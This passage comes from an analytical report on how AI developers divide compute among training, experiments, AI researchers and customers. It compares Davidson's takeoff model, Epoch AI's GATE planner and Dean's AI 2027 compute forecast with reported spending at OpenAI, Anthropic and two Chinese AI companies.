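The automation share sensibly rises as AI takes over more tasks, but Davidson's rule never lets it fall. In the simulation, AI researchers come to need little compute relative to experiments. If labour and experiments are complements, the best share then falls, but the model's share stays at its ceiling.

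### Trading training compute for thinking time

Training and automation compute can partly replace each other. A model often does better with more time to think, for example by writing many answers and choosing the best. Davidson cites a result from OpenAI in which generating 100 solutions to maths problems and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer without enough compute for a very large run could train a smaller model and let it think for longer. (Overtraining, described above, is the same trade in the opposite direction.)

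Davidson expected this to be attractive because, under the best-guess numbers, the world would have far more compute for running AI systems than it could use. A system that matches a human professional needs about 10^16 FLOP per second. A cluster that can do a 10^36 FLOP training run in four months can then run about ten trillion copies of such a system. By comparison, only tens of thousands of people worked on the software behind leading AI systems.

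Suppose the developer can train a model with only 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of what full automation would otherwise need. In Davidson's example, it uses enough compute running this smaller model to have run 100 billion copies of the full-size one, and gets the work of perhaps 1 billion. Davidson guessed that using more running compute in this way could cut the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

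With the trade switched on, the best-guess timeline shortened by about five years. This is plausible given the growth rates above, since effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year takes five years to grow a hundredfold. The version sent to the outside reader had the trade switched off. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that switching it off was a serious mistake, because the results were so sensitive to the trade and developers would almost certainly make it. The reader's own analysis put the possible saving at no more than about a thousandfold. The published simulations include the trade. Davidson gives this as one reason their median date for full automation is ten years earlier than in the model's predecessor, Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which estimates training needs by comparison with biology.

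In the simpler formulas, an extra chip running AI researchers only adds labour on tasks that AI can already do. With the trade, it can also let AI do new tasks, so it is more valuable relative to a training chip. A developer who noticed this would move chips away from training, but in the model the shares still follow their growth rates and stop at the same ceilings.

### What the simulations found

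With best-guess inputs, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 12 years without AI help in research or the economy and about five years with it, so AI help makes the transition roughly 2.5 times faster.

Because most of the inputs were very uncertain, Epoch AI also ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. Half the time it drew a value between the conservative estimate and the best guess, and half the time between the best guess and the aggressive estimate. Some draws were linked, so a run with fast growth in one kind of AI investment, for example, tended to have fast growth in the others. The team redrew the parameters whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. Redrawing lowered the median gap from ten-thousandfold to about two-thousandfold, which is one reason the median takeoff is shorter than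 the five years that the best-guess parameters give.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with a median requirement for full automation of about 10^31 FLOP, instead of the main set's roughly 10^36.

| Result | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years from 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Years from 20% to 100% of research tasks | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
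| Year when AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Years from 20% to 100% of the economy's tasks, lower requirement | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Year when AI could automate all cognitive tasks, lower requirement | 2027 | 2033 | 2054 |

The intervals count only the runs that reach full automation before 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical guide on the model's website, gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. These figures presumably come from another version of the code.

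Three years of AI progress provide a rough test of the model. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, it predicts AI that could automate 20% of the economy's tasks around 2039 and full automation in 2044. By 2039, AI might also have automated 40% of research tasks. METR's estimate for January 2026 is 25% to 50% of research tasks, a range that includes the 40% figure about 13 years earlier than the model predicts.

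A likely cause is that Davidson assumed slow software progress, with efficiency doubling about every two and a half years from human effort alone. METR assumes that efficiency currently grows fivefold a year, which is a doubling every five months. In Davidson's median simulation, software reaches that pace only in the last two years before full automation. Davidson knew the assumption was cautious and estimated that faster progress would bring the dates forward by two to five years.

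### Where the shares rank

Davidson also checked which inputs mattered most, by moving each one from its conservative to its aggressive value and holding the others fixed. These had the largest effects on the length of the takeoff, in order:

1. the training compute needed for full automation
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the penalty for parallel research
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier research tasks are to automate than other tasks
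6. how strongly the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. the limit on trading training compute for thinking time

This list doesn't include the shares, their growth rates or their ceilings. Only the seventh item concerns how developers use their chips, and it describes what the technology allows rather than the allocation rule. If the ranking is right, other inputs mattered more to a forecast in 2023 than the compute split did.

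There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the ranking. Epoch AI itself describes the analysis as superficial. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that changing one input at a time can mislead when its effect depends on the others. The effect of the training share clearly depends on the size of the gap. The share covers a quarter of a wide gap and half of a narrow one, and the ranking measures its effect at the best-guess gap, which is wide.

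The ceiling on the automation share matters little in the best-guess version because Davidson thought full automation would need an enormous training run, which leaves plenty of compute for running AIs afterwards. If a cluster finishes such a run in four months and then uses a tenth of its chips for AI researchers, at 10^16 FLOP per second each, it can run a trillion of them after a run of 10^36 FLOP, 100 million after 10^32, and only 10,000 after 10^28. Davidson accepts that if full automation needs less than about 10^28 FLOP, there may be too few AI researchers to speed up research much. Whether the automation share stopped at 10% or 20% would then matter a great deal, because doubling it would double the small number of researchers. The sensitivity analysis also varied numbers within one allocation rule and never compared that rule with another.

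### Growth rates in place of decisions

The main weakness of the rule is that it sets the shares without modeling anyone's decisions. Davidson lists this among the limitations, writing that the model leaves out the incentives to invest in training runs and research and relies on "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes at the wake-up. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls its growth figures wild guesses based on weakly relevant data. In the simulation, no company compares the value of using a chip for an experiment with the value of using it for a training run. If customers offered to pay ten times as much for AI services, the training share would still rise at the same rate. The model also leaves out rival companies and planning horizons, so neither can affect the training share.

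The wake-up makes this worse because so much depends on its date. The 6% threshold is below the 20% mark, where Davidson extrapolated the automation curve. If the gap is wider and the requirement for full automation stays the same, early tasks become easier and weak but useful AI systems arrive sooner. They speed up research, so full automation comes earlier even though the takeoff lasts longer. The date when every share in the model starts to climb therefore depends partly on a guess about how difficulty varies between tasks.

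A schedule has advantages. Readers can easily see what Davidson assumed and enter another number if they disagree, and the result doesn't depend on companies behaving optimally, which they may not do. Investment in a new technology may also come in a rush once enough people are convinced.

The outside reader also doubted that effective compute is simply training compute times software efficiency. In one comparison, the transformer's advantage over an older neural network design, the LSTM, grew with the size of the training run. If that trend held from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, multiplying the two would understate the gain from this one design change by a factor of about 150. Better algorithms would then help the largest runs most, which is a reason to give training a larger share of compute as software improves.

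The reader also pointed out that growth can become explosive only if the delay between finding an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. Davidson's model has no such delay for software, although a company that moves chips into a training run has to wait months for the new model.

Critics disagreed about whether the model's dates were too early or too late. The same reader thought AI would probably arrive sooner than the model predicted, because new ways of using models, such as letting them reason step by step, can improve them in ways that a measure of efficiency misses. Kannegieter, who presented a separate review to Davidson, gave five arguments for later dates. So far the first critic has been closer. Epoch AI later tried to add the missing incentives in *GATE*, where a planner chooses the split.

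## GATE, where a planner chooses the split

Davidson's compute shares rise at set rates, regardless of how valuable the chips would be in other uses. In Epoch AI's *GATE*, a planner instead chooses the split for every year of the simulation at once, giving training more compute when it is worth more. The planner divides compute only between training and running AI workers, and experiments use none.

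### From money to automation

The model has three modules. The compute module turns money into effective compute, the automation module turns effective compute into tasks that AI can do, and the production module turns the work of people and AI into output. Part of that output pays for more compute.

In the compute module, money can go to chips, to research on better chips, or to research on better algorithms. About 30% of the stock of chips wears out each year, and expanding it quickly is expensive. If Q is the stock of chips in FLOP a year, H is the FLOP a year that a dollar of chips provides, and I_q is the value of the chips added, the planner has to pay

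$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi\, a_Q H}\left[\left(1 + \frac{a_Q I_q H}{Q}\right)^{\chi} - 1\right]$$

With the default values, χ = 4 and a_Q = 2 years, adding 10% to the chip stock within a year costs 1.3 times the normal price per chip, adding 50% costs 3.8 times, and adding 100% costs ten times. Epoch AI based the two years on the time it takes to build a chip factory. It set the exponent to 4 because it judged that chip production is harder to scale up than production of ordinary machinery.

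In the automation module, the largest training run grows each year by the effective compute that the planner allocates to it. Epoch AI treats training as a single run that never stops. How companies divide compute into runs hardly matters, because when compute grows exponentially, the latest additions make up most of the total. GATE measures each addition using the algorithmic efficiency of its own year, which avoids the flaw in the simple 1/(gT) formula.

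Epoch AI assumes that AI can already do 10% of all tasks. Once the run passes a threshold, each tenfold increase adds about another 15%, until AI can do everything at a run equivalent to 10^36.5 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. Thinking time can stand in for part of this. By default, using 100,000 times more compute to run a model makes up for a training run about 300 times too small. The compute needed to match one human worker for a year on task i is

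$$R_i = \max\left(1, \frac{C_i}{C_T}\right)^{2} \times 10^{\,15+9i}$$

where i goes from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest, C_T is the size of the training run, and C_i is the size at which AI can do the task without extra thinking. A run ten times too small makes each AI worker on that task 100 times more expensive. Epoch AI based the cheap end of the scale on software that reads printed characters, and the expensive end on estimates of the human brain's computing power. Matching one person on the hardest task takes about 33 H100s with 2025 algorithms, or 3,300 if the training run is ten times too small.

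The production module combines labour with ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. Tasks are complements (ρ = −0.65), and people move to tasks AI can't yet do.

### What the planner maximises

The planner maximises the value of consumption over all future years:

$$\max \int_0^{\infty} u(c_t)\, e^{-rt}\, dt, \qquad u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

Here c is consumption per person, and u(c) is its value to that person. The rate r is 4.75% a year, which is a discount rate of 5% less population growth of 0.25%. The parameter η, set to 1.45, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A benefit twenty years away counts for 39% as much as the same benefit today, and an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to someone who has become twice as rich. Both effects discourage the planner from giving up consumption now for a much richer future.

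Two budgets limit the planner each year:

$$D + \int_0^1 C_{I,i}\, di \le C \qquad\qquad L c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K \le Y$$

The left-hand constraint limits the combined compute for training, D, and for running AI workers on every task, C_{I,i}, to the stock of effective compute C. The right-hand constraint divides world output Y among chips, chip research, software research, ordinary capital and consumption by L people.

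Because the shares in each budget add up to 100%, the planner has five free numbers to choose each year. Epoch AI simulates 160 years to get reliable results for the first 80, so a computer has to optimize 800 numbers together. It starts from a guess and keeps adjusting the numbers to raise the total value. This search can settle on a plan that is good but not the best, so Epoch AI also checks that a much simpler plan doesn't beat the result.

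In the default version, the planner knows from the start how much compute each task will take to automate, but no AI company has anything like that knowledge.

### Experiments as a line in the budget

Software research in *GATE* depends on money alone:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta_S\, S^{-\phi_S}\, (I_S)^{\lambda_S}$$

S is software efficiency, which initially grows 70% a year, and I_S is research spending in dollars. The starting budget of $5 billion a year is Epoch AI's estimate of the pay of 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. The exponent λ_S is 0.14, so spending a hundred times as much nearly doubles the growth rate. A further term, left out here, slows growth to zero as software nears 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency.

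GATE includes experiment compute in its research budget instead of tracking it separately, and that budget doesn't draw on the planner's chips. Epoch AI chose this to avoid tracking human and AI research labour separately, and argued that a lower exponent can represent bottlenecks. This may be good enough for forecasting the world economy, but it leaves out most of the allocation problem that an AI company faces.

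As a result, research never takes compute away from training. This is a large omission, because final training runs take only a small share of compute in the figures from Denain and Wu. Suppose experiments took two thirds of the compute that the planner gives to training, and software progress stayed the same. The training run would be a third as large, and above the threshold, the share of all tasks that AI could do at any given date would be about 7 percentage points lower.

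GATE also assumes that AI does no research directly. AI workers produce goods and services, so the compute they run on counts as deployment compute, and research speeds up only because a richer world can spend more on it. The model can't show how a company should divide chips between AI researchers and experiments, because it assigns chips to neither.

It also rules out a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) explains that software in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

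### Training first, workers later

The paper plots the split over time without listing its values, but its equations and default numbers show why the planner should begin with training.

At the start, AI can do only 10% of tasks. These are so easy that the world's compute for running AI, about 10^28 FLOP a year, would supply more than a trillion AI workers, or about 350 for each human worker. Extra copies add almost nothing, because people still have to do the other 90% of tasks. The planner also can't save this year's chip time for later, when algorithms will be better, so it gives up very little by using the chips for training.

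Training is worth a great deal more. With full use of thinking time, the training run must reach about 10^28 FLOP to pass the threshold, roughly 230 times its starting size. Running the starting stock of chips for a year nearly provides that much compute if almost all of it goes to training. The next tenfold increase in the run can raise the economy's labour input by up to 60%. Adjustment costs strengthen the case for starting early, because a planner who waited until AI workers were useful would have to buy chips at many times the normal price.

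Running AI workers later takes the largest share of compute because the newly automated tasks need much more of it. A billion AI workers on the hardest tasks would use 10^33 effective FLOP a year, or 100,000 times the starting stock, even after training had reduced the compute per task to its minimum. Epoch AI reports that training compute falls to zero once AI can do every task. The formula for compute per task implies that training should continue a little longer, because a larger run still reduces the compute the hardest tasks need. Either way, the planner eventually gives training a far smaller share than Davidson's rule, which holds that share at its ceiling.

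The drop to zero comes from how Epoch AI defined the benefit of training. A real developer could keep training for tasks that no person can do. Epoch AI warns that the model's predictions are probably poor near full automation and afterwards.

The early part of the path depends on the curve that links compute to automation. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Benzell praised it for separating the compute used to train AI from the compute used to run it, but saw little justification for the shape of the curve. If automation rose smoothly from today's training runs, with no threshold to cross first, AI workers would become useful sooner and the early shift of compute into training would be less extreme.

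### What the default run predicts

The planner invests heavily from the start. According to Potlogea and Ho, the best AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 125 times the $200 billion a year that Epoch AI assumed companies were spending on compute. Almost a quarter of world output goes to AI before AI produces much of value. They explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would eventually go to AI, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years justifies a huge investment.

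World output then grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Growth passes 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when it can do between 50% and 70%. Epoch AI reported in its launch post for *GATE* that, even under conservative assumptions about research, the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put its probability at about one in a thousand. Epoch AI therefore offers three optional changes to the model. The first makes research less productive than the default, to imitate companies that capture only part of its benefits. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation will go, and the third prevents people from changing jobs. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. The first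 change alone barely reduces investment in the opening year. Adding a 50% chance that automation will stall at 30% of tasks reduces investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

In Epoch AI's experience, the inputs that matter most are the compute needed for full automation, the range of compute over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research. Like Davidson's ranking, this list covers technology and leaves out how chips are allocated, but Epoch AI had not compared the planner with any other allocation rule.

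### Equal spending on training and running

Epoch AI had earlier worked out a simpler version of the choice between training and running a model, in the article that describes overtraining. A company wants to give its users answers of a certain quality as cheaply as possible, and it can use more compute for training and less for running the model, or the reverse.

Suppose the company uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) to train a model and 100 to run it over its lifetime, and that ten times more training compute cuts the compute for running it to a tenth. The company could then use 10 for each, for a total of 20 instead of 101, and its users would notice no difference. Training the model even more would raise the total again, so the total is lowest when training and running use equal compute.

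The exchange rate need not be one for one. Let β orders of magnitude of extra training save α orders of magnitude of running compute. If the company spends T on training and I on running, a small move of size t along this trade changes its total to

$$T \times 10^{\beta t} + I \times 10^{-\alpha t}$$

At the cheapest point a small move in either direction saves nothing, so the derivative at t = 0 is zero. This gives βT = αI, or

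$$\frac{T}{I} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

This is the rule of equal value for the last chip-hour again, applied to cost. If half an order of magnitude of training, about a threefold increase, saves a full order of running cost, training should get twice as much compute as running. Starting from the same 1 and 100 zettaFLOP, the cheapest combinations are:

| Exchange rate | Training | Running | Total |
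|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 10 times the training saves 10 times the running cost | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| About 3 times the training saves 10 times the running cost | 5.8 | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| 100 times the training saves 10 times the running cost | 13.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 |

The two amounts stay close unless the exchange rate is extreme. One would be ten times the other only if α/β were as high as 10 or as low as 0.1, and the known techniques are far from either value. The ranges Epoch AI lists for these techniques, taken as rough exchange rates, give training a share of about 37% for overtraining, 50% for pruning (removing parts of a trained model), and 67% for generating many answers when checking them takes little compute. The default trade in *GATE*, where ten times more training compute cuts the compute needed to run the model by a factor of 100, also gives 67%.

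Epoch AI noticed in OpenAI's numbers that training and generating text used similar amounts of compute. It took Sam Altman's figure of 100 billion words a day and counted each word as a token, which gives about 36 trillion tokens a year. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so training on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion. This is suggestive, but it covers only one company in early 2024 and relies on a guess about its training data.

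The equal split between training and running models holds only while a company can use more training compute to save running compute. If it has already used every technique for doing so and customers still want more, running compute can grow far beyond training compute. The result also assumes that the company can predict demand, which is hard for a new product. The calculation leaves out research, so the equal shares apply only to the compute left after experiments. The economist Golub, who reviewed *GATE*, questioned the trade itself because the largest models usually have the highest price per token. Larger models save running compute only if they finish a task in few enough tokens to make up for that, and Golub asked Epoch AI to explain how this works.

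The planner in *GATE* departs from equal shares because it doesn't have a fixed demand to meet. Extra training lets AI do new tasks and also do old ones with less compute, so training is worth more than the cost rule implies until AI can do every task.

### One planner and many companies

Critics can object that no one makes these decisions for the whole world. Several companies compete, and each cares about its own profits and its rivals' next release. Epoch AI concedes that the model can't represent a company that holds back a product or hurries one out to beat a competitor. GATE also has no prices, wages or interest rates for forecasters to compare with real ones.

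Epoch AI uses a planner because any alternative needs a theory of how the AI industry will be organised, and it didn't want to choose one arbitrarily. It calls the planner a benchmark, and a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive. Golub gives the standard economic argument for this, which is that with a sufficiently complete set of markets, competing companies reach the same outcome as the planner, except that they don't count the benefits their research brings to others.

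Those benefits would make companies invest too little in research, and Epoch AI's optional adjustment represents this underinvestment. But Golub points out that in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, companies may invest too much to win. Companies also ignore the harm that AI might do to others, so slower research could be better for society. The adjustment in *GATE* can only lower research spending, and it doesn't account for rivalry.

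Competition could change the compute split in two ways that GATE leaves out. First, companies could duplicate each other's training. A trained model can serve everyone without further training, so GATE's planner trains once for the whole world. If five equal companies each trained their own model, the largest run would get a fifth of the compute, and above the threshold AI would be able to do about 11% fewer tasks. Second, a company in a race may plan only as far as its next release, while GATE's planner looks many decades ahead.

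The planner's $25 trillion for 2025 is about a hundred times actual spending, which is the clearest evidence against treating it as a forecast of what companies do. Potlogea and Ho see the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but they can't identify its main cause and accept that investors may know something the model leaves out. Epoch AI says the outputs are not its forecasts. With an error this large in total spending, the planner is not a reliable guide to how companies divide their chips. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* lists calibrating the model to real-world data as work still to do.

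## The AI 2027 compute forecast and what companies really spend

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (April 2025) starts from one company, whereas *GATE* has one planner for the whole world. Dean assumed the leading company in 2027 would look much like OpenAI, estimated how OpenAI used its chips in 2024, and forecast the share for each use in 2025, 2026 and every quarter of 2027.

### A schedule written by hand

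No formula produces these shares. Dean justifies each row of the table separately and calls the result "a best guess not an informed forecast", a weaker label than the one on the chapters about chip production and ownership. (The same project's later model uses constant shares instead.)

| Use of the company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
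| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Outside customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average stock of chips (H100 equivalents) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

The 2027 columns depend on the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems outperform the best human coders by March 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. The last column is for the version of the scenario in which companies race ahead instead of slowing down.

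Dean expects the company to finish a very large model in 2026 and then keep improving it instead of starting another from scratch. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of learning from text, therefore drops from 60% of training compute in 2024 to 5% in late 2027. Training compute stays roughly level during 2027, partly because the company worries that copying the model's weights to more sites would make them easier to steal. New chips go mainly to experiments. The share of compute that serves customers falls because the company delays releasing its best models while they speed up its own research.

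The stock of chips grows so fast in the forecast that a use of compute can get many more chips even as its share falls. Training's share halves between 2024 and late 2027, but its compute rises from 100,000 H100 equivalents to 3 million.

### Why AI researchers stop at 6%

Dean holds the share of compute that runs AI researchers at 6% so that research labour doesn't grow faster than the compute for its experiments. Experiments therefore take most of the new chips. Compute for experiments grows from 240,000 H100 equivalents in 2026 to more than 5 million in late 2027, while compute for running AI researchers grows from 160,000 to 900,000.

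In Dean's schedule, AI researchers use 40% of research compute in 2026, 30% in early 2027 and about 15% in late 2027. In the Cobb-Douglas model, 15% is the best share for a fully automated company if the labour weight is 0.15, which is towards the low end of METR's range. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a weight of 0.55, taken from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and the best share would then be 55%. But Tadepalli agrees with Dean that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to expand its R&D compute as well.

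### What the 6% buys

In Dean's forecast, 6% of compute is enough in early 2027 to run 300,000 copies of a model, each producing 230 tokens a second, or about 20 times the speed of human thought. By late 2027, the same share runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. Dean's summary gives larger, rounder figures of about a million copies at 50 times human speed, which would produce more than twice as much output.

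The company also has to choose between running many slow copies and fewer fast ones. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and copies that run together on one chip can share that reading. In Dean's example, 1,000 specialised chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The slow setting produces about 15 times as many tokens in total. Dean guessed that the company would choose a setting between these two in 2027 and favour speed later, when extra copies would add less. The formulas for research labour count only the number of copies, so they leave out this choice, which can change the amount of labour from a given set of chips by a factor of ten.

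These figures also allow a rough check on the falling share. During 2027, AI researchers' token output rises 3.7-fold while experiment compute rises 5.4-fold. Counting tokens alone, researchers become scarcer relative to experiments, so a company that treated the two as complements would give researchers a larger share of its chips. Dean's schedule is the best split only if each token becomes worth much more over the year. With the CES formula and a ρ of −0.155, a token would have to be worth about 500 times as much research labour in late 2027 as in early 2027. With a ρ of −0.5, nine times would be enough. A 500-fold jump is conceivable in a story that goes from expert coders to superintelligence within a year, but anyone who doubts that story has reason to doubt the 15% too.

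### What OpenAI spent in 2024

The first column of the schedule is the easiest to check, because journalists have reported OpenAI's own figures. Documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 list $3 billion for training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion for running models, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which would put the full research cost at $2 billion. OpenAI has not explained how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI added them together as $5 billion of R&D compute.

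Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, leaving out trial runs. Because companies pay to train a model some months before they announce it, Epoch counted models released between roughly April 2024 and March 2025.

GPT-4.5 was the most expensive model to train. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars. Some of these estimates have wide ranges, and the high estimate for the video model Sora Turbo is 100 times the low one. The total for all the models was about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute.

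The exact figure is uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that final runs were a small part of R&D. If every input for GPT-4.5 were at the top of its range, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, still under a quarter of the $5 billion. The spending data is weaker, because the investor documents include a projection for the last quarter of 2024 and presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

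### Two smaller companies

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, published their R&D compute bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used these to repeat the calculation of how much went to final training runs. MiniMax had spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, 22.6% of it on final runs. Z.ai had spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, 12.3% of it on final runs.

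To convert published FLOP figures into dollars, Denain and Wu had to guess what share of their peak speed the chips reached. They assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training and drew 50,000 random combinations of speed, price and model size to get a range of costs. For reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), their main text gives 5% to 20% and their appendix gives 1% to 10%. The difference matters because the same run costs more at a lower share of peak speed, and reinforcement learning is a growing part of training.

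MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without it, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a low estimate because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's training cost but couldn't remove its research cost.

MiniMax and Z.ai both spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs, although companies that follow the leaders might be expected to copy what works and skip most of the experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation better than Z.ai does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that followers still spend so much outside final runs because they often need a lot of compute to find out whether a new algorithm works at a large scale. Three companies is a small sample, though, and only one of them was at the frontier.

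All these shares measure spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, because experiments crash, wait for one another and need debugging. If chips in final runs did twice as much work per hour as chips in other R&D, the 9.6% of spending that OpenAI put into final runs would be 17.5% of its R&D FLOP. Dean's shares count chips in use, so they are closer to spending shares than to FLOP shares.

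### What counts as training

Dean gives training 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, while Epoch AI's estimate for final runs comes to only 7% once customers' compute is included in the total. Most of the difference comes from definitions:

| Share of OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Dean's schedule | OpenAI's reported spending | Spending, with only final runs as training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 44% | 7% |
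| Other R&D | 25% | 29% | 66% |
| Customers and monitoring | 35% | 27% | 27% |

Dean's training share agrees well with OpenAI's use of the word "training", which must cover much more than final runs. To explain the 40%, Dean names only a four-month run on 100,000 H100s and two and a half months of reinforcement learning on as many chips. Together these would use about 22% of a year's compute on 250,000 chips, so almost half of the training share went to runs that Dean doesn't name.

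A feedback model should count unreleased runs as experiments and synthetic data as training. If Dean's guess of 20% for synthetic data is right, OpenAI then used about 27% of its 2024 compute on training and 45% on experiments, not 4%.

If final runs also took 7% of compute in 2026, 33 of the 40 points in Dean's training share would be experiments, and AI researchers would use about 9% of research compute that year, not 40%. In late 2027, they would use between 10% and 15%, depending on how much of the remaining training share was also experiments. Their share would rise slightly instead of falling steeply from 40% to 15%. Anyone who cites that fall as evidence that companies will move chips away from AI researchers is relying on where Dean drew the line between training and experiments.

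The worked formula for a fixed deadline gives a similar result. At fivefold annual software growth, spending 9.6% of R&D compute on training is the best choice only for a company planning six and a half years ahead, far longer than any AI company seems to plan. If synthetic data counts as training, the share rises to about 37% and the matching planning horizon falls to 20 months.

### Customers took more, not less

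Dean expected customers to use 30% of the leading company's compute in 2025 and 28% in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers, so the customers' share rose well above the 27% of 2024. Spending reports suggest a similar split. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives $16 billion for the company's total cloud compute that year. Including the chips that Microsoft and others use to serve OpenAI's models would increase OpenAI's total by about a quarter and raise the customers' share to around 60%.

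The forecast's compute totals have held up much better than its shares. Dean assumed an average of 1 million H100 equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI are 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Dean also projected that compute would cost $16 billion in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

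So far, Dean has been right about how many chips the leader would have and wrong about which way customers' share of compute would move. One explanation is demand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A company growing that fast gives up a lot of money, and the chips that money could buy, if it moves compute from customers to research. Dean expected customers' share to fall because the leader would hold back its best models for its own use, and that could still happen in 2027.

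The same article describes how a company can get around the fixed stock of chips that most studies of a software intelligence explosion assume, by renting chips from a competitor. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. The price is up to $15 billion a year, which also covers part of a second site. The deal added no chips to the world's supply, but it let one company get many more within months.

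### AI researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Dean expected AI researchers to use 1% of compute in 2024 and 4% in 2026. No company has published this share, but two OpenAI reports allow a rough estimate. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) put the median researcher's use of coding agents in mid-August at more than $600 a day at list prices, and the top tenth's at more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave a median of $2,400 a day. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers use as much as $23,000 a day.

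List prices include a profit margin. If that margin is half the price, as Epoch AI thought plausible for OpenAI in 2024, and an H100 costs $2 an hour, then $2,400 a day at list prices pays for about 25 H100s running around the clock. In 2024, Dean had guessed about one H100 per employee. Dean's 4% for 2026 comes to 160,000 H100 equivalents. At the median rate of 25 each, a staff of 6,400 would use all of that. A staff of 2,000 to 3,000 would too if heavy users pull the average up to two or three times the median, so 4% was about right for a research staff in the low thousands.

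It may soon be wrong. If OpenAI measured both medians the same way, the median rose fourfold in about three months. Even if the company's total compute kept quadrupling each year, another rise like that would take the share from 4% to roughly 11%, well past Dean's 6% cap. A company could still choose to stop at 6% because it was short of experiment compute. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor for progress" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

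OpenAI also found that in mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. In Tadepalli's task model, a company with 40% of tasks automated needs AI labour worth two thirds of its human labour. At 3.1 agent-days per human day, that requires an hour of agent work to be worth about a fifth of an hour of human work. This seems plausible, since agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in OpenAI's November figures. It was less likely in early 2026, when agents worked far fewer hours.

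Anthropic has come closer to publishing a split. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report three things, including how they allocate compute. According to the company's own figures, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven R&D used about 12% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, and safety work used about 6%.

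Dean's forecast of 4% of all compute in 2026 is about 6% of R&D compute, half of Anthropic's 12%. But the two figures may not measure the same thing. If "AI-driven" work includes experiments that agents start by themselves, some of the 12% is experiment compute, and Anthropic's agents could be using no more than Dean expected. Anthropic's figure also covers only one week at one company.

### How quickly a company can move chips

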